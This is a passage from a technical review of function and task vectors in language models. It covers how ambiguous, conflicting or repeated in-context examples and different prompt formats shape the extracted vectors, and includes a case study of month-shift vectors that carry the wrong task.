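| 3 | Ambiguous | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Clear | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Ambiguous | 0.35 | −0.01 |

When attention between the examples is blocked, the weights mostly increase towards the end of the prompt, and the last example, which is ambiguous, gets the largest. In the intact model, that example gets almost no weight. The two clear examples together get 46% of the total weight when attention between examples is blocked and 77% in the intact model.

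Attention changes in the same way. In past-tense prompts with three clear examples out of ten, the intact model's function-vector heads give the clear ones 61% of their total attention to examples. When the links between examples are cut, this falls to 32%, hardly more than the clear examples' 30% share. Attention shows no such concentration in prompts without ambiguous examples, where the links mainly even out the heads' preference for recent examples.

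These shifts are hard to see by comparing whole vectors, because prompts with only ambiguous examples and prompts with only clear ones produce similar vectors. Their cosine similarity is usually well above 0.6, and often above 0.8.

### Attention routing and content

Reading the other examples could improve the vector by directing the heads to better examples or by changing what the heads pick up from each one. For every token it reads, an attention head uses a key, which affects how much attention the token gets, and a value, which is the content the head passes on. The head compares the keys with a vector computed at the last token. The technical name for this vector is "query", but this report calls it the search vector because "query" also refers to the input that the model must answer.

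Wang and colleagues separate the two by mixing activations from the intact model with activations from the model whose links they cut. Let $F(r,c)$ be the accuracy of the resulting function vector when injected. The routing, $r$, is 1 if the keys and search vectors come from the intact model and 0 if they come from the other one. The content, $c$, does the same for the values. The contribution of routing is the average of its effect under both kinds of content:

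$$\phi_{\text{routing}} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

The formula for content is the same, with routing and content swapped. If accuracy is 40% with neither intact, 60% with only routing intact, 45% with only content intact and 70% with both intact, then routing contributes 22.5 points and content 7.5, which add up to the total gain of 30.

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment in 180 settings with ambiguous prompts, covering six models, five tasks, three prompt lengths and two arrangements of the examples. Routing contributed at least five points in 146 of them. Content did in 56, and in all but three of those, routing did too. In 48 of 90 settings with ordinary prompts, neither contributed that much. Information passed between examples therefore matters most when some of them are ambiguous, and it works mainly by changing which examples the heads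 read.

Wang and colleagues tested what determines that choice by recomputing the search vector after replacing either the examples or the query. On most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples moved attention from the clear examples to the ambiguous ones, while replacing the query mainly reduced the total attention the examples received. Methods that extract a vector with a dummy query should therefore preserve the choice between examples. The exception was capitalisation, where the query had more influence on the choice, so a vector extracted with one query may weight the examples badly for another.

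Good routing doesn't require the model to infer the exact rule. In an exploratory test, Wang and colleagues took the search vector from prompts whose examples repeated the input or reversed the task. The resulting function vectors were often within a few points of the usual accuracy. The search vector may only need to point to the right general area, while the clear examples supply the rule.

### When examples contradict each other

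An ambiguous example is compatible with the intended task, so giving it less weight does little harm. A contradictory example supports a different rule. For example, a prompt might have three clear antonym pairs, "short: tall", "weak: strong" and "small: large", followed by "slow: slow", which fits the low-end rule but not the antonym rule. All four examples identify a rule clearly, so a preference for clear examples would not favour the majority. In the two-coordinate picture, equal weights give $(0.75, 0.25)$, while giving the last example twice the weight of each of the others gives $(0.6, 0.4)$.

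Hendel and colleagues gave a model a prompt with demonstrations of one task and injected a vector for another. This test can't show how a hidden state represents conflicting examples, because the injection erases whatever the demonstrations had put there. Hendel and colleagues also don't report how often the model still followed the demonstrations, so the answers that didn't fit the vector's task may have fitted the demonstrated task or neither.

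In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed examples of different tasks in a single prompt. Some prompts used pairs of numbers in the form "91@83=", and the answer to each example was the first number, the second number or their sum. They extracted task vectors from Llama 3 8B for each task and for several mixtures, and projected them onto two axes. The vectors for mixed prompts lay between those for single tasks, at positions that roughly matched the proportions of the examples. When a prompt had equal numbers of two kinds of example, its vector lay near the line connecting the two single-task vectors.

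The plot suggests a proportional share but doesn't establish one. Xiong and colleagues chose its axes to separate the tasks as well as possible, so a mixed vector could also differ from the single-task vectors in directions the plot doesn't show.

To test the effect on answers, they blended two single-task vectors and injected the result into prompts without examples:

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda) V_2$$

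With intermediate values of $\lambda$, the model gave substantial probability to both tasks' answers, but it gave more to irrelevant answers than when the prompt contained a real mixture of examples, and the probabilities followed $\lambda$ less closely. For translating numbers into German or Italian, irrelevant answers received much of the probability, though the two correct translations usually still ranked highest. Xiong and colleagues conclude that blending vectors can produce mixed behaviour but doesn't fully explain it. They injected only these artificial blends, not the vectors extracted from mixed prompts.

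Even when the examples are in the prompt, the probabilities a model gives to different tasks don't always match the proportions of those tasks among the examples. Xiong and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B equal numbers of addition problems with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish. For one query, the model gave one form of the answer a probability of 52% and each of the other three between 11% and 22%. Models also tend to continue with a single task after the first token of an answer, so the full answer follows only one task even when the probability was split among several.

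### One wrong example against three

The mixtures in these experiments usually gave each task many examples. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested prompts in which only one example conflicts with the rest. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14". Three examples might use addition while a fourth, "7 ? 2 = 5", uses subtraction. In the other task, the model learns what invented words mean, and one example gives a wrong translation. Models do poorly on both tasks without examples. Qwen3-4B gets 37% of the arithmetic questions right with no examples and 99% with four correct ones.

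A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average across four models, and by 58 points in the worst case. The drop persisted even when correct examples outnumbered the wrong one seven to one. The drop also depended on the wrong example's position in the prompt.

The errors mostly followed the minority rule. When the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the new answer used that example's operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama 3.2 3B. With three possible operators, a model that picked one of the two wrong ones at random would match the minority rule about half the time. The higher rates suggest that these models applied the rule in the wrong example instead of choosing a wrong operator at random.

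To look for the two rules inside the models, Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input. Each probe predicted whether a given operator appeared anywhere in the demonstrations. On prompts with three examples of one operator and one of another, the probes detected both, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The researchers also changed the prompt to ask for the operator's name and decoded the hidden states into words. Near the end of one model, the correct operator had a probability of 0.53 when all the examples agreed, and the others had none. With one wrong example, the correct operator had 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. The wrong operator had about 36% of their combined probability, although it appeared in only 25% of the examples.

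Jiao and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible and found two kinds. The first kind concentrates on certain positions, and its output changes a lot when the example there is wrong. These heads are most common in early and middle layers. The second kind, the heads whose support for the correct rule drops most, sits mainly in late layers. Switching off five to ten heads of either kind improved accuracy on conflicting prompts by up to 11% in relative terms, though by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B. Switching off random heads lowered accuracy.

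Task vectors usually come from the middle of the model, before the late heads. If those heads read the wrong example directly and increase its influence, the vector cannot include that part of the effect. A model with the vector injected would then follow the minority rule less often than it does with the examples in the prompt, so its accuracy would be higher but the vector would be less faithful to the examples.

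### What remains of the minority rule

If a prompt has three examples of one rule and one of another, its vector could contain only a trace of the minority rule, or a share proportional to its number of examples. It could also contain information about that rule that doesn't affect the answer. Jiao and colleagues trained their probes to detect whether an operator was present, so the results don't show which of these is true. They gave the same positive label to prompts in which one, two, three or all four examples used the operator. A probe trained this way should respond to a single example whether the hidden state contains a quarter-share of its rule or much less.

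A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds, because a classifier can pick up a direction that later layers ignore. Conversely, a vector can change the model's answers even though decoding it into words doesn't reveal the task, as the title of *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) suggests. The French function vector, for example, works although it decodes to nonsense. Showing that a vector carries the minority rule in a form the model uses requires injecting the vector and checking for answers that follow that rule.

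Even a proportional share in the vector need not produce a proportional share of the answers. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model's behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grows, with a fairly sudden switch from one behaviour to another. Adding a steering vector shifts the curve, so that the model switches after fewer or more examples. A simple formula with the same shape shows what this could mean for a mixed vector. Let $s$ be the majority rule's share of the vector minus the minority's, and let $g$ stand for how strongly the vector affects the output. The probability of following the majority rule is then

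$$P(\text{majority}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-gs}}$$

If the two rules have 0.75 and 0.25 of the examples, $s$ is 0.5. When $g$ is 2, the minority rule has a probability of 27%, close to its share. When $g$ is 10, its probability is less than 1%. A model that always gives its most likely answer follows the majority rule in both cases.

Injection strength affects $g$, and experimenters usually choose it. Wang and colleagues, for example, try many strengths, up to 30 times the original vector in the larger Gemma models, and report the best accuracy. If only the majority rule counts as correct, such a search can favour a strength at which the minority rule has disappeared from the answers, even if the vector still contains it. Prompt selection can have a similar effect. The original recipe for function vectors uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, which excludes those it answers by the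 minority rule.

Existing experiments support the conclusion that the minority rule leaves information in the hidden states, and that its influence on the answers can exceed its share of the examples while the examples are in the prompt. It is still unclear how much of that influence one extracted vector carries, because Xiong and colleagues injected blends of single-task vectors and Jiao and colleagues injected no vector at all. A direct test would extract vectors from prompts with three examples of one rule and one of another, inject them at several strengths on queries for which the rules give different answers, and compare the probabilities of both answers with those the original prompt produces. If a task vector acts like a single distilled demonstration, as one theory proposes, it may have little capacity to represent two rules at once.

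### Adding more examples

More examples should make the vector less dependent on the accidents of one prompt. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, split a task vector into three parts to measure this. If $h_i(K)$ is the vector from prompt $i$ with $K$ examples, $\mu(K)$ the average over such prompts and $\mu(\infty)$ the value that this average approaches as $K$ grows, then

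$$h_i(K) = \mu(\infty) + \underbrace{\mu(K)-\mu(\infty)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{h_i(K)-\mu(K)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The bias is how far the average vector is from its limit, and the variance is how much the vectors from individual prompts scatter around that average. In experiments with simple letter tasks, both shrank roughly in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of examples. Injecting the average of many vectors also gave higher accuracy than injecting a single vector, though averaging can hide differences between inputs or between people.

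For a simplified model with one attention layer, Jiang and colleagues derive where the bias comes from:

$$\mu(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\,\mu(0) + \frac{K}{K+1}\,\mu(\infty)$$

The average vector is a mixture of the zero-shot state, $\mu(0)$, and the limit it approaches as the number of examples grows. The zero-shot state makes up a fifth of the mixture with four examples and a sixteenth with fifteen, so a vector from a short prompt carries more of what the model would have done without examples.

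The limit depends on the examples, not on what their author meant. Suppose that a quarter of the examples follow a second rule, and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the limits for prompts that contain only the majority rule or only the minority rule. In the simplified model, the limit for the mixture is

$$\mu(\infty) = 0.75\,\mu_A + 0.25\,\mu_B$$

More examples in the same proportions bring the vector closer to this mixture and reduce its scatter. They don't remove the minority rule.

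Random errors are less harmful. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy with the examples in the prompt hardly fell until about 40% of the input-output pairs were wrong, then dropped quickly. This seems to conflict with the damage Jiao and colleagues saw from one wrong example. The difference may be partly because random errors pull the vector in many directions and largely cancel out, while an example of a real alternative rule pulls it towards something the model can already do. The prompts also differed in length, with fifteen examples by default in one study and four to eight in the other.

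In the letter tasks, an error near the end of the prompt did more damage than one near the beginning and made the task vectors scatter more. Jiang and colleagues traced the effect of one wrong example through the prompt by measuring the scatter at the separator of each later example. The scatter was greatest at the next example and faded as more correct ones followed. A vector from a single prompt may therefore depend on the order of the examples as well as their content.

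Repeating examples doesn't have the same benefit as adding new ones. When Jiang and colleagues lengthened prompts by repeating the existing examples, neither accuracy nor scatter changed much. This is a problem for tasks with few distinct inputs, such as counting forward through the months. New examples can be equally uninformative if they don't distinguish between the candidate rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that varied how well each example separated two competing tasks. Evidence for the right task grew in proportion to the number of examples if they separated the tasks at all, but otherwise stayed at zero regardless of their number. By the same logic, adding "heavy: light" and "loud: quiet" to "hot: cold" and "fast: slow" doesn't help distinguish the antonym rule from the low-end rule.

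## The same relation shown in different formats

Prompts can show the antonym rule as "hot: cold", as "chaud: froid" or as a multiple-choice question that lists "cold" among its options. If a vector held only the rule, prompts in all three formats should yield much the same vector, and it should work on queries in any format.

Todd and colleagues tested the first of these predictions in GPT-J. They extracted function vectors from prompts in a "Q: … A: …" layout and added them to prompts in 20 other layouts, such as "input: … output: …" and "x: … f(x): …". Average accuracy on the six main tasks rose from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts and from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts with shuffled labels. These results were still noticeably below the 57.5% and 90.8% reached in the original layout, even though only the layout's labels and punctuation had changed. Todd and colleagues describe the two sets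 of results as similar.

They also placed the query word in ordinary sentences and counted an answer as correct if the antonym appeared within the next five tokens. The antonym vector raised the success rate from below 3% to between 46% and 68%, depending on the sentence. The model produced an antonym 53% of the time even when the sentence was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". The French vector did more than its task required, and when the same sentence was about the word "link", GPT-J answered "lien" and continued in French. The demonstrations were single words, so they fit "write in French" as well as "translate this word".

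All of these vectors came from one layout, and only the receiving prompt changed. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf varied both. Nadaf used eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =" for antonyms, and tested each template's vector on the other seven. In Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors reached 74% accuracy both in their own template and in the others. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83% in the same template to 66% in the others.

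This is weaker evidence for a portable rule than it seems, because every template names its task. The receiving prompt already contains the rule, so the vector may only need to make the model act on it. Nadaf also computes each vector as the few-shot average minus the zero-shot average. Because both kinds of prompt name the task, the subtraction could remove part of the rule and leave mostly information about what an answer looks like.

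### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made larger format changes with seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language (usually French), and English multiple-choice prompts with four lettered options. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, through two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a function vector for every prompt, using heads whose causal effects they had averaged across the formats.

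The vectors grouped by format rather than by relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. Antonym vectors from open-ended prompts had a cosine similarity close to zero with those from multiple-choice prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues also tried multiple-choice prompts without letters, in which the model had to give the correct option as a word. The multiple-choice vectors still formed a group of their own, so the separation isn't solely due to the model producing a letter in one format and a word in the other. The vectors may reflect a difference in procedure, since answering a multiple-choice question involves reading and comparing the options, which an open-ended question doesn't require.

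Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked among the ten most important in every format. Within multiple-choice prompts, their outputs grouped by relation, so they carried information about the task. But for the same relation, their outputs in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were again nearly orthogonal, so the difference between formats doesn't come only from using different heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format".

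Near-orthogonality doesn't rule out a small shared part, though. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a relation part of length 1, identical in both formats, and a format part of length 3, with all the different parts at right angles. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is then

$$\cos(v_{\text{open}}, v_{\text{choice}}) = \frac{1^2}{1^2+3^2} = 0.1$$

The two formats' vectors look almost unrelated, although both contain the complete component that encodes the relation. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing the two vectors would make this component easier to find.

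Similarity also doesn't reliably predict a vector's effect, as Wang and colleagues' rebuilt vectors suggested. In Nadaf's experiments, after accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1% more of the variation in how well one template's vector worked in the other template. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a stronger but still moderate link between similarity and effect for steering vectors from text and images, with a rank correlation of 0.38. It also reports that two random activations from the same medium had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the middle layers, so even a high value can mean little.

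With that caution, changing only the language seems to matter less than changing the question type. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted function vectors for one task from prompts in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Cosine similarities between the languages' vectors were 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B.

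### Finding heads that follow the relation

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose output depends on the relation but not on the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of similarity instead of the activations themselves. It has three steps:

1. Record one head's output at the last token of every prompt, and compute the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts.
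2. Give each pair a 1 if both prompts show the same relation and a 0 if they don't, regardless of format.
3. Compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between the similarities and the ones and zeros.

In symbols, the score of head $a_{\ell j}$ is

$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\big(\text{similarities}_{\ell j},\ \text{same relation}\big)$$

A small example with four prompts shows how this separates two kinds of head. The similarities are invented:

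| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

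Head A gets a score of 0.87 and head B gets 0. Head B responds slightly to the relation, but much more strongly to the format.

Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the result a concept vector. It is built like a function vector, except that the heads are chosen without testing whether they affect the answer. Concept vectors group mainly by relation, but those from the same type of question still have a mean cosine similarity of 0.55.

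The two methods select different heads from similar layers. Their top five heads don't overlap in any of the four models, and their top 20 share at most four. The overlap is larger further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

### The "salty" example

To compare the effects of the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues wrote English prompts that mix three examples of one relation with two translations into French, followed by a query. Models tend to continue with the translation, and the vector is supposed to move them to the other relation. In one such prompt the other relation is the antonym and the query is "salty". Llama 3.1 70B initially gives the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. Adding antonym vectors from the three formats raises these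 tokens the most, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", both French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore seems to have carried the antonym rule as well as the language. The multiple-choice vector mainly made the model start an answer such as "(b)", although the prompt had no options.

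Concept vectors were also more consistent across the other relations and models, but their effects were smaller on average. Function vectors from English open-ended prompts, which match the test prompts, gave the largest gains. Concept vectors had hardly any effect on zero-shot prompts. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a concept vector can strengthen a relation already in the prompt but can't introduce one, which would mean it can't replace the demonstrations.

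### Moving head outputs between formats

The usual search for function-vector heads uses intact and corrupted prompts of the same format, which could favour heads that carry the format. Opiełka and colleagues checked by repeating the search in Llama 3.1 70B with different formats for the two prompts. The table gives the largest average rise in the correct answer's probability that any single head produced:

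| Output taken from | Put into English open-ended | Put into French open-ended | Put into multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English open-ended | – | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| French open-ended | 0.41 | – | 0.01 |
| Multiple-choice | 0.23 | 0.12 | – |

In all six cases, the five most effective heads included at least one of the original top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads. The format used in the search therefore doesn't explain why the two methods pick out different heads.

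The experiment also shows that information about the relation can transfer between formats. A head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended answer by up to 23 percentage points, even though function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal. This is consistent with the vectors having a small shared part that encodes the relation and a large part that encodes the format.

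Multiple-choice outputs help here, even though the multiple-choice vector produced only a bracket after "salty". The strength of the intervention could explain the difference. This experiment replaced one head's output at its normal size, while the vector in the "salty" example was the sum of five heads' outputs, multiplied by ten. Multiplication increases the format part along with the relation part, and the format part may then dominate the answer.

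Hardly anything transferred in the other direction, from open-ended prompts to multiple-choice ones. Head outputs from open-ended prompts may lack information about how to pick an option. Individual heads may also have little influence on multiple-choice answers, whatever the source of their output.

### Instructions and demonstrations

A prompt can also state the rule without any examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared them with vectors from demonstrations of the same 50 or so tasks. To score the attention heads, they replaced the instruction with random tokens, unrelated text or an instruction for another task. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from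 below 20% to above 50%.

Instructions and demonstrations mostly led to different heads. The top 20 heads for each had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests they contain different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention.

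Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from the heads found with instructions, using those heads' average outputs on demonstrations, and from the heads found with demonstrations, using their average outputs on instructions. Both combinations lowered accuracy, but the first mostly lowered it less. The effects of individual heads were similarly uneven. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction heads raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.37 percentage points in the demonstration setting, while the demonstration heads raised it by 0.19 points in the instruction setting. Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions use heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, and that learning from demonstrations may be the more basic ability.

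That inference depends on comparing absolute effects. The top heads average 1.47 points in the demonstration setting but only 0.67 in the instruction setting. Relative to these averages, the instruction heads achieve 25% of the possible effect in the demonstration setting, and the demonstration heads achieve 28% in the instruction setting. In the other three models, the relative figures favour the demonstration heads more clearly. Davidson and colleagues point out that a typical head, unlike a top one, has a larger effect in the instruction setting, so larger effects with demonstrations aren't a general feature of the model. Still, the accuracy results are better evidence for the asymmetry than the effects of individual heads.

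A model may have more than 20 heads that carry a task, so a small overlap between two lists of 20 doesn't prove that the model represents the task in two different ways. Pham and colleagues applied two selection methods to the same instructions and got mostly different heads, yet both sets could make the model do the tasks. When they chose heads separately for each task, accuracy was comparable.

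In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a common representation by decoding each head's output into words and keeping the heads whose words describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words fits the task in at least 10% of prompts. But the heads also affected answers. Inserting the heads' average outputs into zero-shot prompts helped to a similar degree whether the outputs came from instructions or demonstrations, and recovered 10% to 90% of performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task didn't help.

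These heads differ from function-vector heads, so they can carry a signal common to both presentations even though function vectors depend on how the prompt presents the task. Unlike concept vectors, that signal can get the model to do a task on a zero-shot prompt.

### Contaminant or part of the demonstration

Whether a vector should keep the format depends on its purpose. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) defines an abstract representation of a concept as one that stays the same when the language, format or medium changes. By this standard, the French words and the bracket are unwanted traces of the format. Opiełka and colleagues instead describe function vectors as equivariant, meaning that they change with the format, and propose writing them as $a(f, \varphi)$, where $f$ is the relation and $\varphi$ the format.

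Opiełka and colleagues counted the English antonym as correct, which is reasonable for a test of abstraction but doesn't measure faithfulness, because French demonstrations may well lead the model to answer in French. A test of faithfulness would compare the French antonym vector's output with the model's answer to a prompt containing the French antonym pairs followed by "salty". If the model answers "sucré", the function vector is the faithful one, and the concept vector has lost the language.

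When a concept vector is added to a prompt, the prompt determines the output language. Opiełka and colleagues used Spanish prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into English, and concept vectors from English demonstrations moved the model towards Spanish antonyms. This is useful for applying one relation in many settings, but a vector meant to replace the demonstrations altogether must also supply the format.

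Function vectors don't preserve the language exactly either. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French translations almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did. The test prompts contained French, so the vector may have indicated only that the output should be in a foreign language, while the prompt determined which one. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found a similar effect in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They extracted vectors from translations of English words into French, German or Spanish, and each vector also moved correct translations in other languages, including Hindi and Japanese, up the model's ranking. Six to eight of the top ten heads were the same for all the translation directions. The ranking measure can overstate the effect, because a word that rises from rank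 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement even though it still has no chance of becoming the answer. Even so, a vector from French examples seems to preserve the translation task better than the target language.

Two formats can also yield vectors that are equally good on average but succeed on different inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors made from the same data with different types of prompt. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. For many pairs of prompt types, the two vectors worked well on largely the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8. The agreement was much weaker across individual inputs, where the performance of vectors from prompts with five examples correlated negatively with that of many others.

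## Month-shift vectors that carry a different task

Average accuracy can also hide a vector that carries a different task from the one in the examples. The August 2026 forum study that listed the three common checks found function vectors that passed all three and still carried the wrong task. The intended task was to shift a month by $k$ places. For $k=3$, the examples pair March with June and April with July, so November should give February. The researchers used Todd and colleagues' method to extract one vector from Llama 3.2 3B for each $k$ from 0 to 11.

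The researchers originally wanted to know whether the twelve vectors form a circle, since language models represent the months themselves on one. They found that the vectors do not. As a control, they also extracted vectors from prompts that used only some of the months: a set of nine, two ranges of six and two ranges of four. The vectors from all four ranges carried the wrong task.

### The checks and the margin score

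With examples in the prompt, the model got more than half of the answers right on every shift in all four ranges, compared with an average of 8% without examples. Vectors extracted from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Even for the range with the worst vectors, injecting them raised accuracy from 8% to 26% and made the correct answer 3.3 times as likely.

With vectors from the September-to-December prompts, 95% of the answers were the month just before or just after the query month. For example, given February and the vector for a shift of five, the model would typically answer January or March instead of July.

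To measure this, the researchers defined a margin score. It is the share of answers that fit the intended task minus the share that fit a rival task, counted only where the two tasks give different answers. The rival here is "name an adjacent month", so they left out shifts of 1 and 11, where an adjacent month is correct, and also 0, where it is only one month off. With $x$ as the query month, and counting round the year, the average over the other nine shifts is

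$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=2}^{10}\Big[P(\text{answer}=x+k)-P(\text{answer}=x\pm 1)\Big]$$

A margin of +1 means the model always gives the intended answer, and −1 means it always names an adjacent month. A margin near 0 can come from an even mixture of the two or from answers that fit neither.

| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the weakest shift | Average margin with the vector |
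|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

With the examples in the prompt, the model was right at least 83% of the time on every shift. Even if all its errors had been adjacent months, its margin would have been at least 0.83 − 0.17 = +0.66. With the vector, the margin in the January-to-June row was −0.31. The examples therefore conveyed the task to the model, and the task was lost when the vector was extracted or injected.

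Copying the example pairs doesn't explain the result either. A vector that had only stored those pairs should work best on the months in them, but the September-to-December vectors had a margin of exactly −1 when tested on those four months alone.

### How the wrong answers tripled accuracy

Without a vector, the model repeats the query month. That is correct for a shift of 0 and wrong for the other eleven, which gives an average of 1/12, or 0.083. Now suppose that the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 work perfectly and the other nine never do. The average is then

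$$\frac{3\times 1 + 9\times 0}{12} = 0.25$$

This accounts for almost all of the 0.26 that the researchers measured. An experimenter who looks only at the average would see accuracy triple and miss that three-quarters of the vectors fail completely.

The same arithmetic shows that the vectors can't be ignoring $k$ altogether, as the researchers describe them. Let $q(d)$ be the probability that the model names the month $d$ places after the query. If $q$ were the same for all twelve vectors, the average accuracy would be

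$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=0}^{11} q(k) \le \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. An accuracy of 0.26 is possible only if the vectors differ in ways that reflect $k$, most likely at shifts of 0, 1 and 11.

The other nine vectors may also keep some information about $k$. The adjacent answers were split almost evenly between the month before and the month after, but that figure pools all the shifts. Each vector could produce either month at random. Or the vectors for small shifts could mostly produce the next month and those for large shifts the previous one, since a shift of ten is the same as going back two. The vectors would then have kept the direction of the shift but lost its distance. Counting the two kinds of answer separately for each $k$ would show which explanation is right.

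### A large component common to all shifts

The stability check has a similar weakness. All the shift vectors shared a main component that made up 80 to 95% of them, and the number of months appeared only as a small correction. If two vectors share a component that accounts for 95% of their squared length, their cosine similarity is 0.95 even when the rest of one is unrelated to the rest of the other. A high similarity between two extractions is therefore mostly evidence that the common component is stable.

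The small correction was real, since vectors for different shifts differed 9 to 16 times as much as two extractions of the same vector. But the restricted prompts gave the most stable vectors, at 0.991 to 0.993 compared with 0.980 for the full set. Prompts that reuse the same few months resemble each other more, which probably makes their averages more alike, regardless of which task they carry.

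The common component may simply tell the model to answer with a month. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, separate a part that identifies the possible answers from a part that picks the right one. If $w_y$ is the direction that raises the model's score for label $y$, and there are $K$ labels, the two parts lie along

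$$d_{\text{recognition}} = \sum_y w_y, \qquad d_{\text{learning}}(y) = w_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y} w_j$$

The first direction favours all the labels over other words, and the second favours one label over the rest. On two tasks with two labels each, injecting the parts separately had effects that matched these roles.

Horiba and colleagues studied only classification, where the second part can favour a particular label. A month-shift vector can't favour a particular month, because the correct month changes with the query. If every month is correct equally often, the twelve directions $d_{\text{learning}}(y)$ average to zero. The vector would have to encode the shift size in some other form that later layers can combine with the query.

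*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests why extraction might favour the first part. The attention heads that recognise the task attend mainly to the labels in the examples, while those that choose among the labels attend more to the query. A function vector averages over many queries, so it should better preserve the output of the task-recognition heads.

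### Fewer distinct months

Every prompt had the same number of examples, so prompts limited to a few months repeated those months. The researchers attribute the wrong task to this lack of variety. Consistent with this, the margin falls as the number of distinct months drops from 8.6 to 3.0. Few-shot accuracy on the weakest shift, however, is higher in every range than in the full set, so choosing prompts for extraction by few-shot accuracy would have favored the ones that produced the wrong vectors.

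This pattern is unusual, since *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes varied examples as beneficial when the same examples serve every query, and repeating examples brought little gain in the letter tasks of *From Compression to Expression*. The researchers attribute the pattern to the model having fewer ways to be wrong when there are fewer months. That explanation is probably incomplete, because accuracy didn't drop when they tested query months that never appeared in the examples. The trend also isn't steady, since the weakest shift does worse with four months than with six.

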